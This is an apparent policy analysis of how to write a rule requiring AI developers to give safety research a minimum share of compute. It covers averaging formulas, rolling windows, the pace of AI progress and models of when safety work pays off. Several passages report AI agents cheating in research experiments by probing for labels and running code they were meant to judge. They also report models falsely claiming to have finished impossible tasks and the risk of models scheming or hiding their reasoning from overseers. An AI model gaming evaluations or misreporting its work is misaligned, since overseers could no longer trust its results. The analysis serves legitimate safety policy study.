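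The better formula depends on how safety research turns compute into knowledge, which nobody has measured. In Gan's baseline model, what safety researchers learn in a month depends on their share of compute, regardless of the number of chips, so 20 percent in January is worth as much as 20 percent in December and the mean of shares is the better measure. Gan also tries variants in which the compute-dependent part of learning grows with the square root of the company's total compute. In the doubling example, that part would proceed about 1.9 times as fast in December as in January at the same share. Since December has 3.6 times the compute, the most accurate measure under those variants would fall between the two formulas.

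A mean of monthly shares has a more practical weakness. A developer can raise it by concentrating safety work in quiet months, when a given share takes less compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute a month for half the year and 400 a month for the other half, when it does its heavy training. If it gives safety 40 percent in the quiet months and nothing in the busy ones, its mean share is 20 percent, but safety has received 240 of 3,000 units, or 8 percent.

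A developer may also be able to create a quiet month if the rule counts only compute in use. It could leave most of its chips idle, run ten units of safety work and nothing else, and record a share of 100 percent, which alone would add 8.3 points to its annual mean. Idle chips are expensive, so few developers would do this on purpose, but a delay in connecting a new data center could have much the same effect. The AI Futures Project lists idle compute as a separate category that a rule could target. Counting available capacity instead of use would prevent the problem under either formula.

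The ratio of totals has the opposite bias, toward safety work in the busiest months. The same developer could give safety nothing in the quiet half and 25 percent in the busy half, for a ratio of 20 percent and a mean of 12.5 percent. This seems to be the less harmful bias, because developers probably train their largest models in the busy months. But the harm depends on the order of the months. If the quiet half comes first, safety researchers start the busy half with no earlier work to build on, and if capabilities are also advancing faster than before, they advance further before safety work begins.

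A drafter who can't decide could require the averages from both formulas to meet the floor. The quiet-month and busy-month schedules would each fail one test. Using both formulas adds a second calculation and makes the rule harder to explain.

### What the accounts have to contain

The ratio of totals is easier to audit. An auditor needs two sums for the window, and entering work in the wrong month doesn't change the result as long as the correct month and the recorded month both fall inside the window. Under a mean of shares, the month matters a great deal. In the doubling example, moving 20 units of safety work from December's records to January's leaves the ratio of totals unchanged but raises the mean of shares by 1.2 points, because 20 units are a fifth of January's compute and a small part of December's. A company close to the floor would therefore be tempted to backdate safety work.

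With a mean of shares, the effect of an honest mistake also depends on the month. Wrongly labeling 10 units of work as safety raises the ratio of totals by 0.4 points in any month, but it raises the mean of shares by 0.8 points in January and 0.2 points in December. Auditors of a mean of shares would therefore have to check the months with the least work most closely.

Such mistakes are likely, because compute accounts will contain estimates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes accounting standards for laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. The standards would count everything a developer spends on a model, allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, and require an itemized report that justifies each estimate and exemption.

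Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of less than $6 million, as an example of what happens otherwise. That figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model that DeepSeek used to help train it. A developer under a safety floor has the same incentive to keep the total small, because a smaller denominator raises its safety share. The itemized report that Casper and colleagues recommend would work for a ratio of totals with little change, although a safety share would have to cover the whole company rather than a single model.

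Both formulas also need a common unit, because an hour on one chip can provide more computing power than an hour on another. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of those shipments doubled. If the rule counted plain chip-hours, a developer could give safety researchers its oldest chips and keep the newest for training. Converting everything into the equivalent of one standard chip, Nvidia's H100, as Epoch AI does, avoids this.

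The rolling window requires more bookkeeping than either formula does, since the company must keep its accounts up to date all year instead of assembling them once. Developers don't appear to be ready for this. According to Gan, Anthropic states in its registration statement that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its one published safety share covers a single week. But this problem seems temporary. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measures including compute allocation. Those evaluators could add up twelve monthly totals.

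For a company whose compute is growing, the better choice is therefore a rolling year with a ratio of totals, tested monthly. The rule could require that, at the end of each month, safety effort over the preceding twelve months be at least 20 percent of all counted effort over the same months, measured in a standard unit of computing power. If regulators can't get monthly accounts and must use calendar years, they should use the mean of shares, count available capacity so that idle months don't help, and accept that a determined developer could still go 19 months without safety work.

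## Convert the window from calendar time into AI progress

Even a rolling year with monthly tests lets a developer go for months without safety work. How much that matters depends on how far its models advance in the meantime.

The progress multiplier, p, is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than at a stated earlier pace. If they now advance twice as fast as in 2024, p is 2 relative to 2024. At a constant multiplier, a window of W months contains:

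progress in the window = p × W months at the old pace

If the multiplier p changes partway through a window, the window's old-pace progress is the sum of each stretch's length times its p. The table shows the old-pace progress in four windows.

| Window | p = 1 | p = 5 | p = 10 | p = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| One quarter | 3 months | 15 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
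| One month | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months | 4.2 years |
| Two weeks | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 1.9 years |

At a multiplier of 10, a monthly window is nearly as loose as an annual window was at the old pace. At 50, even a two-week window is looser than that annual window. Most current estimates fall between 1 and 3. The last two columns apply to scenarios in which automated research keeps speeding itself up.

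A multiplier also needs a measure of capability on which equal steps are equally large. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such measure. One more point on a benchmark can be a small improvement or a huge one, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same rise in temperature. The choice of unit can even determine whether progress appears to accelerate. If the longest task a model can do goes from one hour to two and then to four, progress is steady when counted in doublings but accelerates when counted in hours. So a rule that relies on a multiplier has to specify the measure as well as the baseline.

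### How fast AI is advancing now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of each test task by how long people took to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth in a year, 1.8-fold in a quarter and 1.2-fold in a month.

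A developer with flat compute that can switch at most half of it to safety could go at most 7.2 months without doing any safety work and still meet a 20 percent annual floor. In that time, the length of tasks its models can complete could double twice, from ten hours to forty.

The multiplier p is the new growth rate, 3.3 doublings a year, divided by an earlier rate, so it depends on which earlier rate is chosen. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the trend from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, which makes p about 1.7 or 1.8. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. That is three doublings a year, which makes p only 1.1.

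Estimates of long time horizons are also noisy. Cotra explained in March that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update added longer tasks, which should reduce the noise. It also added tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on those. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on work with checkable answers may therefore overstate progress on choosing what to research.

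OpenAI's record of pretraining loss gives a much larger multiplier. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. The loss measures its errors on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

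overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the levels involved. OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and 4.6 months at the recent one. At the recent rate, a developer could cover that distance inside a single 7.2-month gap.

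But 7.1 is a poor estimate of how much faster AI as a whole is advancing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal. The earlier pace on this measure was close to zero, so dividing by it makes almost any later progress look like a huge acceleration.

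The recent drop may also include older work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once when it fixed the problem. gw doesn't insist on this but treats it as the default explanation. The cause matters less for a safety rule than for a forecast. If two years of research reach the models in a few months, safety researchers have only those months to deal with the result, whoever did the research. The cause does matter for the next window, because a company can use up a backlog only once.

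METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the closest thing to a direct estimate of the multiplier. Anthropic shared internal data on training, benchmark scores and unreleased models with METR, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

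Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, it is better evidence than employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

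The estimate depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz writes that, based on Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument fails when the internal models are included. A regulator that tested only released models could therefore miss an acceleration until well after it had started.

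Averages also hide short bursts of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's best models gained the equivalent of 2.86 doublings in time horizon in the two months from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. By the title's count, the multiplier for those two months was above 4. The estimate is converted from another index, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But a developer knows its own training schedule, so it could time a gap in safety work to coincide with a burst.

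### How much faster could it get?

Some evidence suggests little or no recent acceleration. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), looked at Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The top score to date began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and its rate of increase was roughly constant before and after that change. OpenAI's models accounted for the change, while the rate for Anthropic's models doubled similarly in late 2025. If AI agents had sped up the whole industry a second time, the top score should now be rising four times as fast as it originally did, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the gains from reasoning later.

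This objection weakens METR's explanation more than its number. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast as before whatever the cause, but if the cause is a delayed one-time gain, it gives no reason to expect another doubling.

Epoch AI's findings on acceleration are mixed. In April it found that three of four measures had accelerated with reasoning models. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the group cautioned that the speedup might not be general. In November Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the index, higher than the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra would have predicted. One high score doesn't establish a new trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*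 (2026) describes a METR note from December 5 that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss data break their trend while Epoch AI's index and another index, MCI, do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

The conversion also depends on the choice of trend line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data well.

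| Measure | Earlier pace | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons (Kinniment and colleagues) | Trend from 2019 through 2025 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Time horizons (Kinniment and colleagues) | METR's original plot, in Newsroom America's summary | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss (Cotra and Denain) | 2022 to early 2026 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic's capabilities (METR) | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3–3) |
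| Anthropic's capabilities (dprkay) | Before Claude Mythos | 1.63, after a jump |
| Best score on Epoch AI's index (nostalgebraist) | Since the 2024 speedup | About 1 |

A multiplier of about 2 is a reasonable working figure for Anthropic today, but the industry-wide multiplier could still be close to 1.

Forecasts are much higher because automation is not yet complete. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if the speedup then stops growing.

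Whether it would keep growing depends on a feedback loop. Better models do more research, which produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual way to model this, with a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given performance. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because each round of improvement speeds up the next by more than diminishing returns slow it down; if r is below 1, progress slows. In Davidson's illustrative chart, which holds the amount of hardware fixed, the explosive curves rise steeply five to eight months after automation. An annual window that opened on the day of automation would still have months left by then.

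The main argument against such an explosion is that research also needs compute for experiments, so adding AI researchers achieves little if they are all waiting for the same chips. In the strongest version of this argument, extra labor hardly helps unless compute growth speeds up as well. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules that version out, since compute growth hadn't accelerated, but that a bottleneck could still appear later. Anyone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation will be less convinced. Davidson answers that if AI labor didn't cause the speedup, research effort must have become more productive than people thought, which also strengthens the loop.

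A related argument is that past data make r look too high because some algorithms help much more at large scale. In Davidson's invented example, a technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run and 4 times in a run with 100,000 times the compute. If compute stayed fixed during an explosion, developers would miss most of that gain. Davidson expects the error to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months and compute doesn't grow much in between. In another invented example, a year's algorithms look about 3 times as efficient when the new model also gets three times the compute, and 2.5 times as efficient when compute stays the same.

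A drafter writing a rule meant to last several years therefore can't assume that p will stay near 2, though none of this justifies a confident forecast of 10 or 50.

### A year in which the pace keeps doubling

Suppose the pace of progress doubles every quarter, so that p is 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the four quarters of a calendar year. The year contains 3 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 45 months of progress at the old pace, or 3.75 years. The same developer as before has flat compute, can use at most half of it for safety, and must meet a 20 percent annual floor. Its safety work takes 4.8 months at the maximum rate, which leaves a gap of 7.2 months.

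If the developer does its safety work last, the gap runs from January to early August. That covers the first two quarters and 1.2 months of the third, which contain 3 + 6 + 4.8 = 13.8 months of old-pace progress. If the developer does its safety work first, it finishes in late May and then sprints. The gap then covers 1.2 months of the second quarter and all of the third and fourth, which contain 2.4 + 12 + 24 = 38.4 months of old-pace progress.

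| Schedule | Time without safety work | Old-pace progress in the gap | Share of the year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late catch-up | First 7.2 months | 13.8 months | 31% |
| Early safety work, then a sprint | Last 7.2 months | 38.4 months | 85% |

Both schedules give safety exactly 20 percent of the year's compute, and both gaps are equally long, but the sprint contains almost three times as much progress as the other gap. Early credit can therefore be a larger loophole than late catch-up when progress is accelerating. This is easy to miss because a developer that does its safety work first looks more responsible than one that puts it off. The sprint is worse if safety research from the spring no longer applies to the autumn's models.

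A rolling year doesn't prevent the sprint. The safety work from January to May stays in the window until the end of December, so the developer doesn't have to start replacing it until the new year.

Growing compute narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. If compute doubles every six months and the rule uses a ratio of totals, early safety work takes 6.8 months because the developer has fewer chips at the start of the year. The sprint shrinks to 5.2 months but still contains 73 percent of the year's progress. Late catch-up takes less time, so its gap grows to 8.9 months and contains 46 percent of the year's progress.

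The example ignores any effect of the allocation on the pace of AI progress. But a developer that gave half its compute to safety in the spring would slow its capability research then and speed it up during the sprint. That could put even more of the year's progress into the gap or delay the acceleration.

Replacing the annual window with a rolling quarter shortens the longest gap from 7.2 months to 1.8. A gap of that length contains 1.8 months of old-pace progress in the first quarter and 14.4 months in the last, slightly more than the 7.2-month gap contains under late catch-up. The shorter window cuts the worst gap from 38.4 months of progress to 14.4, but a rule that was strict in January is eight times looser by October when measured in progress.

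### Setting the window from a tolerated amount of progress

A drafter can also work backwards, by deciding how much progress a developer may make without safety work and then calculating the window. Call the tolerated amount T, in months at the old pace. With a floor f and a maximum safety share m, the longest gap in a rolling window is (1 − f/m) × W, so:

W = T ÷ (p × (1 − f/m))

For a tolerance of six months, a 20 percent floor and a maximum of 50 percent, the windows are:

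| Multiplier | Longest acceptable window |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months |
| 2 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.3 months |
| 8 | 1.25 months |
| 50 | 6 days |

Six months is only an example, and the right T can't be calculated because it depends on a judgment about risk. With fixed windows, a developer can join a gap at the end of one window to a gap at the start of the next, so each window would have to be half as long.

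The right multiplier is the highest one the drafter expects while the rule is in force, because an average makes the gap too long when progress is fastest. In the accelerating year, the average multiplier is 3.75, which gives a window of 2.7 months and a gap of 1.6 months. In the last quarter, a gap that long would allow 12.8 months of progress, more than twice the tolerance.

If a drafter sets a five-month window assuming a multiplier of 2, but the true multiplier is 8, the developer can go three months without safety work while its models make two years of progress at the old pace. That is four times what the drafter meant to allow. The developer would still pass every test, so the problem would not show up in its compliance record.

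The opposite mistake causes more ordinary problems. If the drafter assumes 8 and the true figure is 2, the window is about five weeks and the longest gap contains only 1.5 months of progress. Developers would have to interrupt training to meet the floor, even when a large block of safety testing was due a month later. Some would breach the rule because of an outage or a delayed experiment, and others would fill the time with safety runs of little value. But companies would complain quickly, and a regulator could lengthen the window. Changing the rule later can't undo the harm from a window that is too long, because the missing safety work had to be done before the model existed.

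Estimates of the multiplier also arrive late. The faster pace at Anthropic dates from about October 2025, but METR did not publish its assessment until November 2026. If the pace doubled every quarter, a year-old estimate would be too low by a factor of sixteen. A cautious drafter could start from 3, the top of METR's interval, and allow for one more doubling before the next review. With a six-month tolerance, that gives a window of about seven weeks. A window that closes when models reach a set capability level would not require this forecast, but it would require a trusted measure of capability.

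## Decide whether later safety work can make up for earlier neglect

An averaging window counts an hour of safety work the same whenever a developer does it within the window. This is nearly harmless over a month, but over a year it could badly overvalue or undervalue late work. Work done in January may protect models that work done in December would be too late to protect. But AI systems in December may also do in a day what took researchers a month in January. The window should be short if early work is worth much more, because catching up later would replace only part of what the developer skipped, while a long window does little harm if late work is worth more.

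### One reason to wait and several to start

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) lists the main considerations. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, was thinking of work over decades, but most of the considerations also apply to a company's work over a year.

The reason to wait is that people see distant problems poorly, so they often work on the wrong ones. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

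Four effects favor starting early. The sooner researchers find out that a program is heading the wrong way, the more effort they save. Training people benefits the work in every later year. Early labor can also attract more labor, for example by raising money or recruiting. Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can start. A builder can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers are available. Ord was least sure of the last effect and noted that examples from business suggest delays of a couple of years at most, though a couple of years is still longer than any averaging window a drafter is likely to choose.

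In a postscript, Ord credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason to work early, which is that it hedges against the danger arriving soon. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it comes soon, people will have done little work by then, so each extra hour will have counted for more.

The balance between earlier and later safety work has changed since 2014, when Ord relied on a survey whose median respondent expected roughly human-level AI around 2040. With AI that far off, nearsightedness was a large problem. It is a much smaller problem for a developer choosing between safety work in spring and in autumn, because the developer is already training the models in question. The problem grows if progress accelerates, because autumn's models may then differ greatly from spring's.

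### Work that has to come before something else

Serial depth matters most when AI systems help with safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a common plan for this. Human researchers first confirm that one generation of AI agents is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Those agents then help assess the next generation, which helps assess the one after that. Proponents hope that each step is small enough for the current agents to manage.

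A developer that trains three generations of models before catching up on safety work has skipped two steps. It could go back to the last model it assessed and work forward again, but in the meantime it would be using models that nobody had assessed. Spending extra compute on safety later in the year wouldn't change what those models had already done.

In most sciences, late correction is tolerable because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe way to do this. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error, and the harm could be irreversible. Defenses outside the company can also come too late. IFP warns that in some fields, such as biology, new AI capabilities may help attackers before anyone can develop countermeasures, and that faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

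Some research may also become harder to do. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, today's models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways, so researchers can often catch them, but that may not last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The report is based on 25 expert interviews, according to the UK AI Security Institute's introduction to it, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, so it is informed opinion rather than measurement. If these experts are right to worry, a developer that postpones a study of how models reason may find that its new models no longer reveal their reasoning. It could still study its old models if it had kept them, but that would help only if the results carried over to the new ones.

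### How much can stronger models speed up safety research?

The best argument for waiting is that AI systems may soon do safety research far more cheaply than people can. The best-known evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents scored 97 percent on a problem where two human researchers had scored 23 percent. IFP's report calls these figures performance improvements, but each is the share of a performance gap that the group closed, and what they prove depends on how the experiment was designed.

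Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student had four billion. In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The score was the performance gap recovered:

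gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60 percent and a student trained on correct answers scored 80, a student that reached 64.6 would recover 23 percent of the gap, and one that reached 79.4 would recover 97 percent. (These test scores are invented.)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, each proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings with the others. They reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

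The comparison favored the agents. They had several times as many working hours as two people could fit into a week and, according to Anthropic, started from the human result. They could also invent methods, while the humans tuned existing ones. The result still matters for a timing rule, because a developer catching up in December would have the same advantages. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

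The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Because agents could submit answers for scoring without limit, some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. On a programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgments.

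A follow-up study was closer to the work developers do before a release. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on small models. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after six hours of work.

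The best methods closed 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking, in which a model games its goal, and 82 percent for deception, but only 26 percent for sycophancy. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would have done with more time.

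If these results hold for larger models, a developer could postpone some repairs for months and then finish them within days. Each agent in the study cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips for training. Early repairs also might not last. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, lists as a limitation that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. If they don't, a developer that made repairs early would have to repeat them after such training.

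### Why the speedup may not reach the hardest work

In both experiments the agents had a score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Deciding whether ten reassuring experiments mean that a new model is safe is a fuzzy task, and people are often bad at it. All ten may rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, in which case together they provide little more evidence than one would.

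Training agents on human approval makes this worse because the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss. Some of this is already visible in company tests cited by Bowkis and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task in 29 percent of cases.

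If a company used thousands of agents to catch up on safety work, reviewers would also have a lot to check in a short time. A company with enough chips can multiply its agents by ten in a day, but it can't multiply its experienced reviewers that quickly. Under a rule that counts compute, the company would be credited with having made up the shortfall long before anyone understood the results.

How much people still contribute depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found that giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas, and that agents are poor at finding where another agent cheated. These findings are compatible because agents can improve a model's score without much help once a good test exists, but people are still needed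 to design the test. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude from their own work that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

AI systems may speed up capability research before they speed up safety research by as much, because capability results are easier to measure. A developer that delays safety work until research agents improve could end up with agents that are excellent at building the next model but mediocre at assessing it. If that mismatch is temporary, safety work is most valuable while the mismatch lasts, and a developer gains little by having agents do the work afterward.

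### Gan's model of safety research during rapid progress

Gan's paper on compute allocation expresses the case for early safety work in equations. The developer starts with the same compute split, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Its models go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, while its compute doubles every six months. The modeled danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

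Safety research builds a stock of knowledge. In the baseline, the amount added each month is:

monthly knowledge = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

Half of the learning at the starting allocation needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from watching its models in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share from 5 to 20 percent only doubles that half and makes total learning 1.5 times as fast.

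Knowledge then reduces the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet:

hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−knowledge)

Halving every later hazard takes eight months of research at a 5 percent share and a little over five months at 20 percent. The hazard without knowledge has two parts. One builds up for as long as a dangerous model is in use, and the other comes from each advance in capability, however quickly the developer makes it. If H is the total hazard over the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

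Knowledge therefore reduces less hazard the later it arrives, and knowledge gained in the last month reduces almost none. According to Gan's Proposition 4, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall over the 18 months. In the baseline, it falls by at least 10.5 percent a month while the developer is free to adjust both shares. The ratio falls because less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, each percentage point of compute serves more customers as the company grows, and better models make that service more valuable.

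The proof requires that returns to both safety compute and customer service follow a square-root function, that a cap on lost services is binding, and that safety research does not become more productive over time. Compute's growth rate must also be at least twice the discount rate, which is easily true here. The model assumes that the danger ends after 18 months, but Gan shows that continuing danger would slow the decline, not reverse it.

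Gan then looks for the safest allocation that reduces service to customers by no more than 11.5 percent, with capability research kept at 50 percent. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Starting with more than a third of compute in safety and gradually cutting that share to 5 percent lowers the probability to 51 percent. About 17 points of this 24-point reduction come from doing more safety work, and 7 come from doing it earlier. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14 percent, compared with 16 percent for the constant share.

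These numbers come from a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan set the 0.086 so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent, which is also the group's judgment. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well and can't be evidence that it does. It can show how the value of a schedule depends on assumptions about learning.

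### The front-loaded plan is less early than it sounds

Gan's safest plan lowers the safety share as capability rises, reaching the 5 percent minimum halfway to the capability endpoint. But progress in the scenario is slow at first, so the developer stays above that minimum until month 15 of 18.

When compute is growing, giving safety a constant share of it puts most of the safety effort late. The last six of the 18 months contain 57 percent of all the compute and the first six only 14 percent, so a flat 14.8 percent share divides safety compute in the same proportions. In Gan's front-loaded plan, the amount of safety compute stays roughly level. If the company starts with 100 units of compute a month, safety gets more than 33 units a month at the start, a little under 30 in month 15 and 40 at the end.

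Whether a rule accepts such a plan can depend on how the average is calculated. In a simpler version, safety gets 25.8 percent of compute for about a year and 5 percent after that, which lowers the risk to 52 percent. Over the 18 months, this plan's mean of shares is 19 percent, but its ratio of totals is 14.1 percent, below the constant plan's 14.8 percent. A floor of 14.5 percent on the ratio of totals would therefore reject the safer plan and accept the constant one.

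### Does the share matter, or the amount?

Gan's baseline assumes that learning depends on the share of compute, regardless of the number of chips. This is the assumption most favorable to early work, and it is doubtful. Someone working out how to interpret an experiment may not need more chips every month, but a team running thousands of agents learns more with more compute.

In Gan's variants where the compute-dependent half of learning also grows with the square root of total compute, the growth of compute is no longer a reason to favor early work, but the other two reasons remain. An equally doubtful assumption is that better models make capability research ten times as productive over the 18 months but don't make safety research any more productive. Gan tries a threefold rise in safety research productivity, which doesn't reverse the decline in the safety ratio at any point. The experiments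 with research agents suggest that the rise could be larger, at least for tasks with clear scores.

The table applies Gan's equations to four schedules under these assumptions. The last three use the same amount of safety compute, 14.8 percent of the 18-month total, and cost customers roughly the same. A rule based on the ratio of totals over an 18-month window would therefore treat them identically. Gan's paper gives the 75, 58 and 59 percent figures, and the others follow from its equations.

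| Safety share | Baseline | Learning grows with compute | Safety research becomes 10 times as productive | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 59% | 82% | 66% |
| Late: 5% for 12 months, then 22% | 68% | 46% | 74% | 49% |
| Even: 14.8% throughout | 58% | 35% | 69% | 44% |
| Early: 28% for 12 months, then 5% | 51% | 30% | 68% | 45% |

In the tenfold column, total knowledge at a 5 percent share is the same as in the baseline, but more of it arrives late, so the starting risk is higher. Comparisons down a column are more meaningful than comparisons across columns.

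The late schedule is the worst of the three in every column, but by much less when both changes apply. Catching up in the last six months reduces total hazard by 45 percent as much as steady work does in the baseline, and by 80 percent as much with both changes. The early schedule's advantage over the even one shrinks to one point when safety research becomes ten times as productive. It disappears with both changes, partly because diminishing returns reduce the benefit of any schedule that concentrates the work.

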